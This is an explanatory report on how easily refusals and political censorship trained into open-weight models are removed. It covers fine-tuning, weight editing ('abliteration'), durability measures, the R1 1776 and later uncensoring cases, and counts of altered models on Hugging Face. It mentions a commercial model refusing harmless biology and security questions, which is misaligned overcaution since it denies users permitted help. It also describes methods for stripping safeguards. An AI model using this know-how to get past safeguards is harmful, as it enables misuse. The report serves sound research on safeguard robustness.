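# How durable value constraints are once a model's weights are public

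## Open weights, trained refusals and what durability means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model is a network of many simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit acts on another. Together the weights determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. People often call such models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code. This makes little difference to someone who wants to change how a model behaves, because the weights are enough to do that.

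Developers usually give their models value constraints before release, meaning trained dispositions to decline or slant certain answers. The most familiar is refusal, in which the model declines a request for help with something like a weapon or a fraud. Some models also have political constraints, which make them avoid or slant answers on politically sensitive subjects. All of these constraints are stored in the weights, the file of numbers that the public receives. The model's capabilities matter too, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that open-weight models now tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

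### How a refusal gets into the weights

Training has two main stages, and refusals come from the second. In the first, pre-training, the model learns language, facts and skills from an enormous amount of text. This is the expensive part. OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100 data-centre processors, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting model has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end processor.

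Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but has no settled policy about what to decline. The model acquires that policy in post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains ChatGPT models by first training the base model on ideal responses written by people or other models, then having it generate its own responses, scoring them, and adjusting the weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. Post-training includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse at this stage too.

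Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data. It can teach a model to refuse certain requests or to stop refusing them. Once the weights are public, it doesn't require the developer's permission or computers.

### The knowledge underneath

Refusing to answer is different from lacking the knowledge to answer, though the user gets no answer either way. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pre-training, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. Jain and colleagues (2023) compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely unchanged, in a passage that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses as an epigraph.

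*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's willingness to help with dangerous requests separately from its knowledge of related subjects. To measure willingness, it counts how often the model complies with openly dangerous requests. To measure knowledge, it uses a multiple-choice exam on related biology, chemistry and computer security, with questions harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal, the exam can still be scored by taking whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

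Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, collected answers from two open-weight models to 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 harmful requests. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to ordinary requests, while half of one model's answers to harmful requests began with the same few words. The researchers then trained a model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, and separately with a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. The model learned both responses about equally fast, within roughly 100 training steps. These results would fit a model that was learning to produce a set phrase on a cue, almost regardless of what the request was about.

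Further training easily weakens trained refusals. In one comparison, after a model was trained on stock refusals, 24% of its answers to harmful requests were judged harmful. After further training on harmless material, the share was 87%. With refusals that explained what was wrong with each request, the share was lower at both stages but still rose from 11% to 70%.

An older paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), located the thinness elsewhere. It argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), and that the rest follows much as it would have before the training. This shallowness comes partly from the usual training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly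 as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. The staged training made models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening words of an answer, but this does not show that the safety training would survive a change to the weights.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides some evidence from inside the network as well. It tracked an open model, OLMo-3, through training, using intermediate versions published by the developer. The internal pattern that represents moral content formed during pre-training, rotated once in later training, by about 40 degrees, and then stayed stable. The pattern behind refusals was mostly new. Its similarity to the nearest forerunner in the base model was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. With the refusal pattern removed, the model went from refusing a quarter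 of the test requests to refusing none, but it still judged right and wrong about as well as before (0.73 against 0.75). The main causal result rests on this one fairly small model, and a Llama model in the same study seemed to draw on moral content more broadly when refusing, so the same structure may not exist in all models.

A model can also actually lack hazardous knowledge, if the developer filters that material out of the training data. Making the model willing to answer would then reveal much less.

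### Safeguards that stay behind

When someone uses a chatbot through a company's website, filters screen the inputs and outputs, staff or software watch for patterns of abuse, and the company can ban accounts. These external safeguards are separate from the model and run on the company's machines.

None of these safeguards binds someone who runs a private copy. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think that worth doing, but they call such tools trivial to disable because the user can simply not run them. The model card for gpt-oss accordingly warns businesses that they may need to build extra protections to match those around OpenAI's hosted products. The only constraints that remain in a private copy are those that come from training, through what it put into the weights or kept out of them.

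Once a model is downloaded, its refusals are the only safeguard against misuse. On a hosted service, a filter may still catch what the model fails to refuse, and a persistent abuser may still lose their account.

The freedom to alter the model is also much of the reason for releasing it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders can audit a model's flaws, run it on premises where sensitive data must stay, and fine-tune it for languages that commercial developers neglect. A constraint that held only because nobody could fine-tune the model for anything would remove most of these benefits. The hard part is making the constraint difficult to remove while keeping other changes easy.

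### No recall

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

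If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss that August, OpenAI could have apologised and published a corrected file, but it could not have fixed the copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI said when it released the models that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access. Casper and colleagues, who draw this contrast, report that the larger gpt-oss model is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from a single hosting site.

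Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues expect to deter many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or uploaded elsewhere. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. If, two years after release, someone finds a cheap way to strip a model's refusals, it will work on every existing copy, and releasing a better-protected successor will leave those copies just as vulnerable.

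### What counts as durable

Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. If so, there is little point in asking whether someone can remove a constraint. The useful quantity is the price. Durability, in the sense used from here on, is the least effort that removes a constraint while the model keeps most of its ability. Written out:

durability = the smallest cost of any tampering that (a) raises unwanted answers to a chosen level and (b) leaves at least a chosen share of the model's general ability.

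Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals while fine-tuning it for customer service has tampered with it. Besides fine-tuning, the main route is weight editing, which changes the weights directly without further training. The press calls this "abliteration" when it is used to remove refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues found that it took less computing time than fine-tuning and degraded the model's ordinary answers less.

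The effort needed to remove a model's safeguards can be measured in training examples, training steps, computing time, money or skill, and it is hard to convert one measure into another. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses examples, and says that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 of them can reverse protections meant to resist misuse. Others count the training steps a model can resist, but even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. Suitable training data might be harder to obtain than computing time or money, but nobody seems to know.

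Condition (b) is easy to forget, and leaving it out distorts the results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models and counted a result only if the model's score on an exam of general knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than a tenth of its starting value. When they dropped that condition and looked only for the most harmful-seeming answers, one model's score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to everything but gets most of it wrong. It could still produce abuse or crude propaganda, which take little competence, but as a guide to building something dangerous it is much less worrying than a model that agrees and answers correctly.

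To measure unwanted answers, Hossain and colleagues used a harmfulness score. An automated grader reads each answer to a harmful request and rates it from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied, how specific the answer was and how convincing it sounded. Convincing is not the same as correct, which is one more reason to test ability alongside it. Dombrowski and colleagues combine the two by multiplication:

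effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × share of exam questions right

In an invented example, a model that complies with 5% of dangerous requests and gets 70% of the exam right scores 0.035, the product of the two. If its refusals are removed cleanly, so that it complies with 95%, the score rises to 0.665. If the removal is clumsy and also cuts exam performance to 30%, the score is 0.285. Even that overstates what the damaged model knows, since random guessing among four options gets 25%. The researchers call the difference between the scores before and after removal the safety gap, and it widened with size across two families of models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. That makes sense if larger models know more, because removing their refusals then exposes more knowledge.

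These measures are usable but rough. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, when a model lost a tenth or more on the main exam, it also lost at least a tenth on each of four other ability tests in 79–89% of cases, so the main exam is a tolerable substitute for the others. The harmfulness score agreed less well with three other measures of harm (correlations of 0.54 to 0.71), and small differences in the score between studies mean little. The score is useless for testing political constraints, because a frank answer on a subject that a censor dislikes is not a harmful answer. Testing for such answers requires different questions.

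The word "least" creates a subtler problem, because no experimenter can try every method. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each kind on each model, which is thorough by the standards of the field but still a small sample of what is possible. Measured durability is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If someone later finds an easier method, the constraint was already weaker than the measurement suggested.

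Durability also depends on whose effort one counts. Bengio and colleagues say that many people who download a model will lack the skill or incentive to strip its safeguards, and Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take serious computing power and expertise even to run and fine-tune. But once one capable person has altered a model and put it online, everyone else only has to download it. A constraint that might hold for years against an amateur working alone might therefore last only a few days if the amateur can wait for an expert to share the altered model. Any estimate of durability needs to specify both the kind of user and the length of time.

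## Cases in which political constraints were removed

Several companies have publicly removed political constraints from open-weight models and published scores from before and after the change. The best-documented case involves R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released with downloadable weights in January 2025. According to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026), many reports followed that R1 would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre or the mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

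### R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a copy of R1 altered by ordinary fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary of the release, describes the training data as 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics that China censors, each paired with a factual answer and reasoning written out in R1's usual style. Perplexity published the new weights, and their download page recorded 57,030 downloads in one month.

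eWeek gives an example of the difference. To a question about Taiwan and Nvidia's share price, the original R1 replied with China's claim to the island and no financial prediction. R1 1776 wrote a financial analysis that mentioned possible Chinese retaliation through export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks.

To check its work, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade each question or sanitise the answer. Perplexity also ran the original and altered models through standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, reports that the altered model performed on par with the original and that its core reasoning was unharmed.

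Microsoft trained its own altered R1 in 2025. The model's documentation, *MAI-DS-R1*, gives more detailed figures, comparing it with the original R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776. Microsoft had a product to promote, but its table is still the fullest public comparison, and some rows show weaknesses in R1 1776 that Perplexity's own tests could not have revealed.

| Microsoft's tests | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
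|---|---|---|---|
| Answered on blocked topics (3,300 prompts, 11 languages) | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well the answer met the question (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| General knowledge exam | 86.7% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded (320 requests) | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |

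Perplexity's claim of equal ability holds up well in English, but in Chinese, R1 1776 lost 8.4 points on school mathematics. Perplexity's tests were in English, so they would not have shown this loss. The loss is slightly less than a tenth of the starting score, which would fall just within the limit on lost ability that Hossain and colleagues set. Microsoft's version lost nothing on the same problems, so the damage probably came from how Perplexity trained the model and was not an unavoidable result of removing the political constraints.

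R1 1776 complied with about 13 more of the 320 harmful requests than R1 did, a small change. Microsoft's version complied with fewer than half as many as R1, because Microsoft had mixed 110,000 safety examples with roughly 350,000 examples on topics where it thought R1 was biased. A developer can evidently loosen a political constraint and tighten refusals of harmful requests in the same round of training.

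### What R1 had learned to avoid

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, examined the constraint itself. They first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. One of OpenAI's models also declined about 83% of the prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics, because many of them asked for something harmful. The researchers therefore discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe and kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 questions in English.

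R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped that step on these questions. In 97.3% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it refused openly. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship.

R1's political constraints appeared in privately run copies, so they must be in the weights. Naseh and colleagues believed R1 was the first model with such constraints in its weights, but there is an earlier case. In June 2024, Willison (2024) relayed tests of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2, which called Taiwan "an inseparable part of China" when a question was worded one way and self-governed since 1949 when it was worded another way. Some fine-tuned versions of Qwen 2 seemed free of the problem eight months before R1 1776 was released.

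R1 was more consistent than that. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 censored every answer on 66 of them. The lowest rate, on the Great Leap Forward, was still two thirds. Language made more difference than topic. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. (The English rate is 100% only because the researchers had selected the questions that way, so these figures can't show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese.)

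Censorship also depended on the type of task. The researchers asked R1 to summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had vanished from the Chinese internet, and saw no sign of censorship. They also found a workaround that left the weights unchanged and produced full answers to 97.9% of the questions R1 had censored. So R1 had the knowledge, but its training had attached a set response to direct questions on certain subjects. This is much like the thin refusals that Zhang and colleagues found in other models.

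DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples produced with R1. These models inherited hardly any of the censorship, censoring between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. Naseh and colleagues then tried to pass it on deliberately by adding 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and training a model about a hundredth the size of R1 on the mixture. That model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics that the 30 examples had not covered. A few examples can therefore install a political constraint, but the constraint doesn't pass to a new model unless the training examples contain it, and DeepSeek's samples apparently contained very little censorship.

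The researchers put all 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and got no refusals or canned answers. They reached the model through Perplexity's own service, so they tested the service along with the weights. Still, their result agrees with Microsoft's 99.1%, and together the two tests leave little doubt that the overt form of the constraint was gone.

### Blocking outside the model

Much of the censorship that users of Chinese chatbots experience comes from the hosted service, not the model's weights. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, themselves, it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 questions. The same model was far stricter on Alibaba's website.

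*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference, shows where this extra blocking happens. In March 2025 the researchers sent 80 sensitive queries, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, to the online services of Baidu, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They repeated every query five times and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's server, which contains more than the user sees on screen.

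The services blocked content at three points: when the query arrived, when the model searched the web, and while it was writing its answer. Four of the five services blocked queries very consistently, but the blocking of answers was much less consistent. Sometimes the server had already sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before an error message replaced it on the screen. In those cases the model had not refused to answer, and a separate filter blocked its response.

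Ablove and colleagues think companies add these filters because training alone is too unreliable to satisfy Chinese law. The rules took effect in August 2023 and forbid generative AI services to produce content that incites subversion of state power, among other things. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a report by the news site anoni.net, notes that the rules exempt research and applications that don't serve the public in mainland China. The report found no provision specifically on publishing weights. Developers may train the constraint into the weights simply because the same model has to serve the public in China.

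The filters on a company's website don't come with the model's weights, so a screenshot of a blocked answer there is poor evidence about the open-weight model of the same name. For the same reason, an altered model that answers freely should be compared with a privately run copy of the original.

### Later removals

Perplexity's method was expensive because R1 has 671 billion parameters. Naseh and colleagues write that academic researchers cannot afford to train a model that size further. Later removals of political constraints often changed the weights more directly.

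In November 2025, Multiverse Computing, a company that compresses AI models, announced a version of DeepSeek R1 with political constraints removed. The company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025) reports that this version has 300 billion fewer parameters than the original and needs half the memory, with no loss of accuracy on reasoning tasks. A month later the company removed political constraints from a Qwen model. Its *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) reports that this took no new training data and did not change the model's behaviour on prompts the original did not censor. The company also published its test questions and code, which few others have done.

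Two more cases followed in July 2026. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) says that the company found and removed the weights behind the political restrictions while leaving refusals of harmful requests in place. The altered GLM scored within three points of the original on most tests. It fell from 42 to 38 on one test and rose from about 26 to 30 on another, which gives some idea of how much such scores vary.

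Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 3 billion downloads, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026), and two companies have modified Qwen models to remove political constraints. In October 2026, Interpretic AI edited the weights of Qwen3.8-27B. Another language model judged both versions' answers to 113 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and classified 98 of the original's answers as censored, compared with 4 of the edited version's. Hirundo, which repairs models for business customers, further trained a Qwen model for programmers. On Hirundo's own 500 questions, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%. The anoni.net report on both cases had found no outside replication of either result by November 1.

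Not every attempt works. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, a hobbyist's model page, describes fine-tuning Qwen3.8 on data that had brought the earlier Qwen3.6 to a perfect score on 18 questions about China. Qwen3.8's score rose only from 10 to 12, and the model failed the questions about Tiananmen every time. One person's attempt with such a small test can't show that Alibaba made the constraint harder to remove. If Alibaba did, Interpretic still got past it with a different method.

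### Measuring slant

Most of these before-and-after scores count how often a model answers. Slant in the answers is harder to measure. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions to Chinese, American and other models for the testing company Vals AI. Recent Chinese models, except DeepSeek's latest, rarely refused. They often endorsed Beijing's official positions instead, though some criticised the Chinese government at length.

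A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model favors a government. In *Model Audit*, a study of answers about political leaders, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST, reported in a September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), the American models were three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

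That December CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI measured the average percentage of party talking points that each model's answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, as high as the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but only 7% in English. The question set had grown since September, so the two rounds aren't comparable. CAISI is also a government body assessing a rival country's products, but a private European test also suggests that Chinese models give slanted answers. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics, and Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that only 17% to 41% of the answers were balanced.

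Ozerov also found that most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, though the effect was smaller in the American models. American companies presumably don't train their models to favour Beijing, so some of the slant probably comes from the Chinese text in every model's pre-training data. Fine-tuning aimed at 300 forbidden topics might not affect that part. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen did lean less towards China in Ozerov's tests, but the original lean "can still creep out".

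### The dispute over neutrality

The companies' reports show that removal is possible and roughly how much training it takes, from no examples to hundreds of thousands. They are much weaker evidence that the altered models are neutral. There is a reasonable argument for Perplexity's promise of "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". A stock statement about national reunification does not answer a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, so almost any attempt at an answer is an improvement. Interpretic drew its test from the 145 questions in a *PNAS Nexus* paper, which found that models developed in China gave more refusals and more inaccurate answers than other models. Microsoft's scores for how well answers addressed the question also rose after both removals.

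The objection is that someone had to write the new answers. The Decoder reports that Perplexity called getting accurate replacement answers one of its biggest challenges and did not disclose exactly where it got them. Perplexity also chose the topics, which were those that Beijing suppresses. The model therefore had 40,000 training examples of how to write about China but, as far as anyone has said, none of how to write about other governments.

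The best evidence on this point comes from Naseh and colleagues, who compared R1 1776's answers to 600 of their questions with those the original R1 gave under their workaround. One OpenAI model rated the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen in 1989 and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. Both errors exaggerate his prominence as a dissident, as one would expect if training had replaced one slant with another, but one example can't establish a pattern.

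The researchers also found that in 70% of cases, R1's answers were closer than R1 1776's to those of a third OpenAI model, which they treated as relatively unbiased. This is weaker evidence because it measures resemblance to one American company's product. Ozerov's definition of a pro-China lean has a similar limit, since it includes describing the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". A model could score well on either measure by adopting American assumptions. The accuracy result deserves more weight because Qin's biography is a matter of record, but it would be more convincing if people had checked the answers against documents instead of one language model grading another.

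Slant can also appear in responses to requests that aren't political. Hirundo had its Qwen model write the same web application many times, changing only the sentence that named the client. Standard attacks broke into 70% of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those written for a Chinese one. Hirundo chose this task because it showed the gap most clearly, and it cannot tell whether anyone intended the gap. After the removal, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but in another comparison the American contractor's code was still less secure than a neutral client's.

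## Cases and counts of released models with refusals removed

Perplexity announced its changes to R1 and published test scores. Most people who remove a model's refusals of harmful requests are hobbyists or small teams. They upload the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, often with little more than a label such as "uncensored" or "abliterated".

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that the number of these uploads first jumped after Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and jumped again as other developers published models. By September 2025 there were 4,386 altered versions of Llama models alone. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 16.6% of altered versions published before March 2025 and 32.1% of those published afterwards, while the share for Google's Gemma rose from 4.2% to 11.9%. OpenAI's gpt-oss has also been altered. VentureBeat describes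 a version of the smaller gpt-oss model that Jack Morris, a researcher at Meta, returned to something like a base model. It no longer reasons before it answers, and many of its restrictions are gone.

Reliable figures for how soon an altered version appears are scarce. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that an American startup launched a version without most of the refusals on August 31, so the gap was at most 30 days. Someone else may well have released an altered version sooner.

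The family shares may reflect how popular each family is rather than how weak its refusals are. People seem to alter Qwen models mainly because so many people use them, according to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), a study by the firm 10a Labs. The share of Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, and Sokhansanj suggests that their safeguards may be harder to remove, but perhaps people just weren't very interested in Phi.

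### Counting them

There are at least five counts of altered models on Hugging Face, and they measure different things. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a small set of known cases and ran it over more than 700,000 models for *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. Sokhansanj searched names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest alteration, including loose ones such as "roleplay". Garcia and colleagues also searched by keyword, but then used a language model to sort the 17,727 results and removed 30% as irrelevant. The other two counts appeared in the press, in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* and in Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), on the news site Transformer.

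| Source | Count runs to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models picked out by a classifier | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match certain keywords | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | March 2026 | Repositories since January 2024 that a language model judged relevant | 12,360 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as "abliterated" | Over 6,000 |
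| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

A repository is a page on the site that holds a model's files. The totals fall towards the bottom of the table because the press counts rely on a few labels, not because altered models became rarer. NPR gives about 600 abliterated models for 2024, so that label alone became ten times as common in roughly two years. Neither press count is well documented. NPR cites NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, as finding that abliterated models outnumber those altered in other ways, but doesn't make clear whether the total of 6,000 also comes from NCITE. Stokel-Walker doesn't say who made the July count.

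Most of the entries are copies. Of the 12,360 repositories that Garcia and colleagues found, only 3,471 held a newly altered model. Another 8,164 held versions of those models that other people had compressed to run on home computers, and the rest were mostly blends of several models. If the July list had the same mix, which nobody has checked, its 6,500 entries would include about 1,800 newly altered models, many of them based on the same few originals. Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models by September 2025, so altered models are a very small part of the site.

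The counts also miss a great deal. Nobody can count the copies that people alter and keep to themselves, and Garcia and colleagues left out Chinese hosting sites, private repositories and direct downloads. People who ruin a model while trying to remove its refusals have little reason to upload it, so the public record consists almost entirely of successes. A count of several thousand therefore shows that removal is common, but not how often it fails or how much work each success took.

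The change in the rate of uploads is better evidence of how much effort removing refusals takes. Garcia and colleagues write that until November 2025, it required a working knowledge of how models represent things internally. Then a developer released a free tool that automated the job. People had published about 89 newly altered models a month in the 22 months before the release, and they published about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work had once needed a senior specialist and that now anyone with a $400 laptop could do it. Some of the increase may reflect enthusiasm for a new tool, but the tool also made refusals much easier to remove, even though the original models had not changed.

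### What a label is worth

Anyone can label a model "uncensored", so the label needs checking. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five originals. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the originals with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and in a sample of 300, its grades for whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's in all but one case.

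The label is usually accurate, but the models that carry it vary widely in how often they comply. The most compliant model answered nearly every request, while others still refused a fair number. Compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75% on requests for harmful instructions, such as fraud scripts, and rose least on requests for biased or discriminatory text. The five original models used for comparison also varied, and one of them, a small DeepSeek model, already complied with 39% of the requests.

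Sokhansanj chose only twenty models, favouring large, recent ones from different families, so the average may not hold for the thousands of others. The test also measured whether the models were willing to answer, not whether their answers were right. Only about 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or gibberish, which rules out severe damage but not the subtler loss of ability that Hossain and colleagues check for with their exam.

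There is better evidence for one current model, GLM-5.3. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested it in September 2026, it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. A hobbyist who published an altered GLM-5.3 claims that version refuses 7.5% of requests. The full compliance and the 7.5% refusal rate come from different tests, so they don't really conflict, but they show that a user can't tell from a model's label exactly how much refusal remains.

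Download counts are an even rougher guide to use than labels are to behaviour. The repositories in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single popular Qwen model. An earlier count on the same site by Lin and colleagues gives an average per model that works out to about 179 million downloads in total, four times as many. Much of the difference must come from which models each study included. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many separate people download a model, and someone who runs it on a fresh rented machine each day may download it each day. One person can also download it once and pass it to hundreds of others. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how people use open models, describes the site's historical download data as prone to large variations and features that nobody can explain.

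### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face restricts content designed to damage or gain unauthorised access to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to the copy of its rules in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their content to make child abuse or pro-terrorist material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas notes that another clause lets the company act case by case on material outside the listed categories, but doesn't define the criteria.

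These rules depend on what a model was designed to do, so a model with its refusals removed is hard to classify. It will write malicious code if asked, but it will also write a crime novel or tell a nurse a medicine's lethal dose, and its maker may have had no particular use in mind. In practice, the best evidence of what it was designed for is what the uploader says about it.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that a month later the site still hosted other altered models from the same uploader, including another GLM-5.3 whose name didn't mention attacks. Leaving those up would make some sense if the company was enforcing its rule on design, but it also left up other people's models that were openly advertised for attacks. The makers of one said they had tested it by generating working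 ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

Lin and colleagues found that 16.52% of the altered models they studied had a "Not For All Audiences" tag, and treated this as Hugging Face identifying breaches of its policy. That reading is doubtful. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the tag as a notice that can be added to a model's description so that visitors don't come across violent or sexual content unexpectedly. Some uploaders presumably add it themselves, and a tagged model stays available in any case.

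Taking a model down has limited effect when copies exist elsewhere. After Garcia and colleagues had gathered their data, Hugging Face's second-largest repackager of altered models disappeared from the site, along with its 936 compressed versions. The researchers write that copies persist elsewhere but don't say how many. Image models provide a clearer case. When the sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

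A host could fairly easily make altered language models harder to find by acting against a few accounts. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies that Garcia and colleagues counted, and 20 accounts served 85.8% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Acting against them would inconvenience many casual users, but a capable person could still alter the original model again.

### Access for sale

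Someone who can't run a large model at home can now pay to use an altered one. The startup behind the August version of GLM-5.3 sells it for security testing and other work that ordinary models refuse. By its own account, the startup removed the mechanism behind refusals and left the model's reasoning and coding unchanged. The company told Wright its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright suggests the intended customers are developers annoyed by mainstream models, particularly Anthropic's Fable 5, which many customers said refused harmless questions about biology and computer security.

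Wright calls it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing all safeguards, and quotes the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, who called the launch a "nightmare scenario". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The objection is fair, but the company running a hosted service can at least cut off an abusive customer.

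Such services used to be unusual. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one altered model among 529 on a large site that resells access to models. Garcia and colleagues describe a second company that commissioned an altered Mistral model from a well-known hobbyist. Other people then published 73 compressed copies of it.

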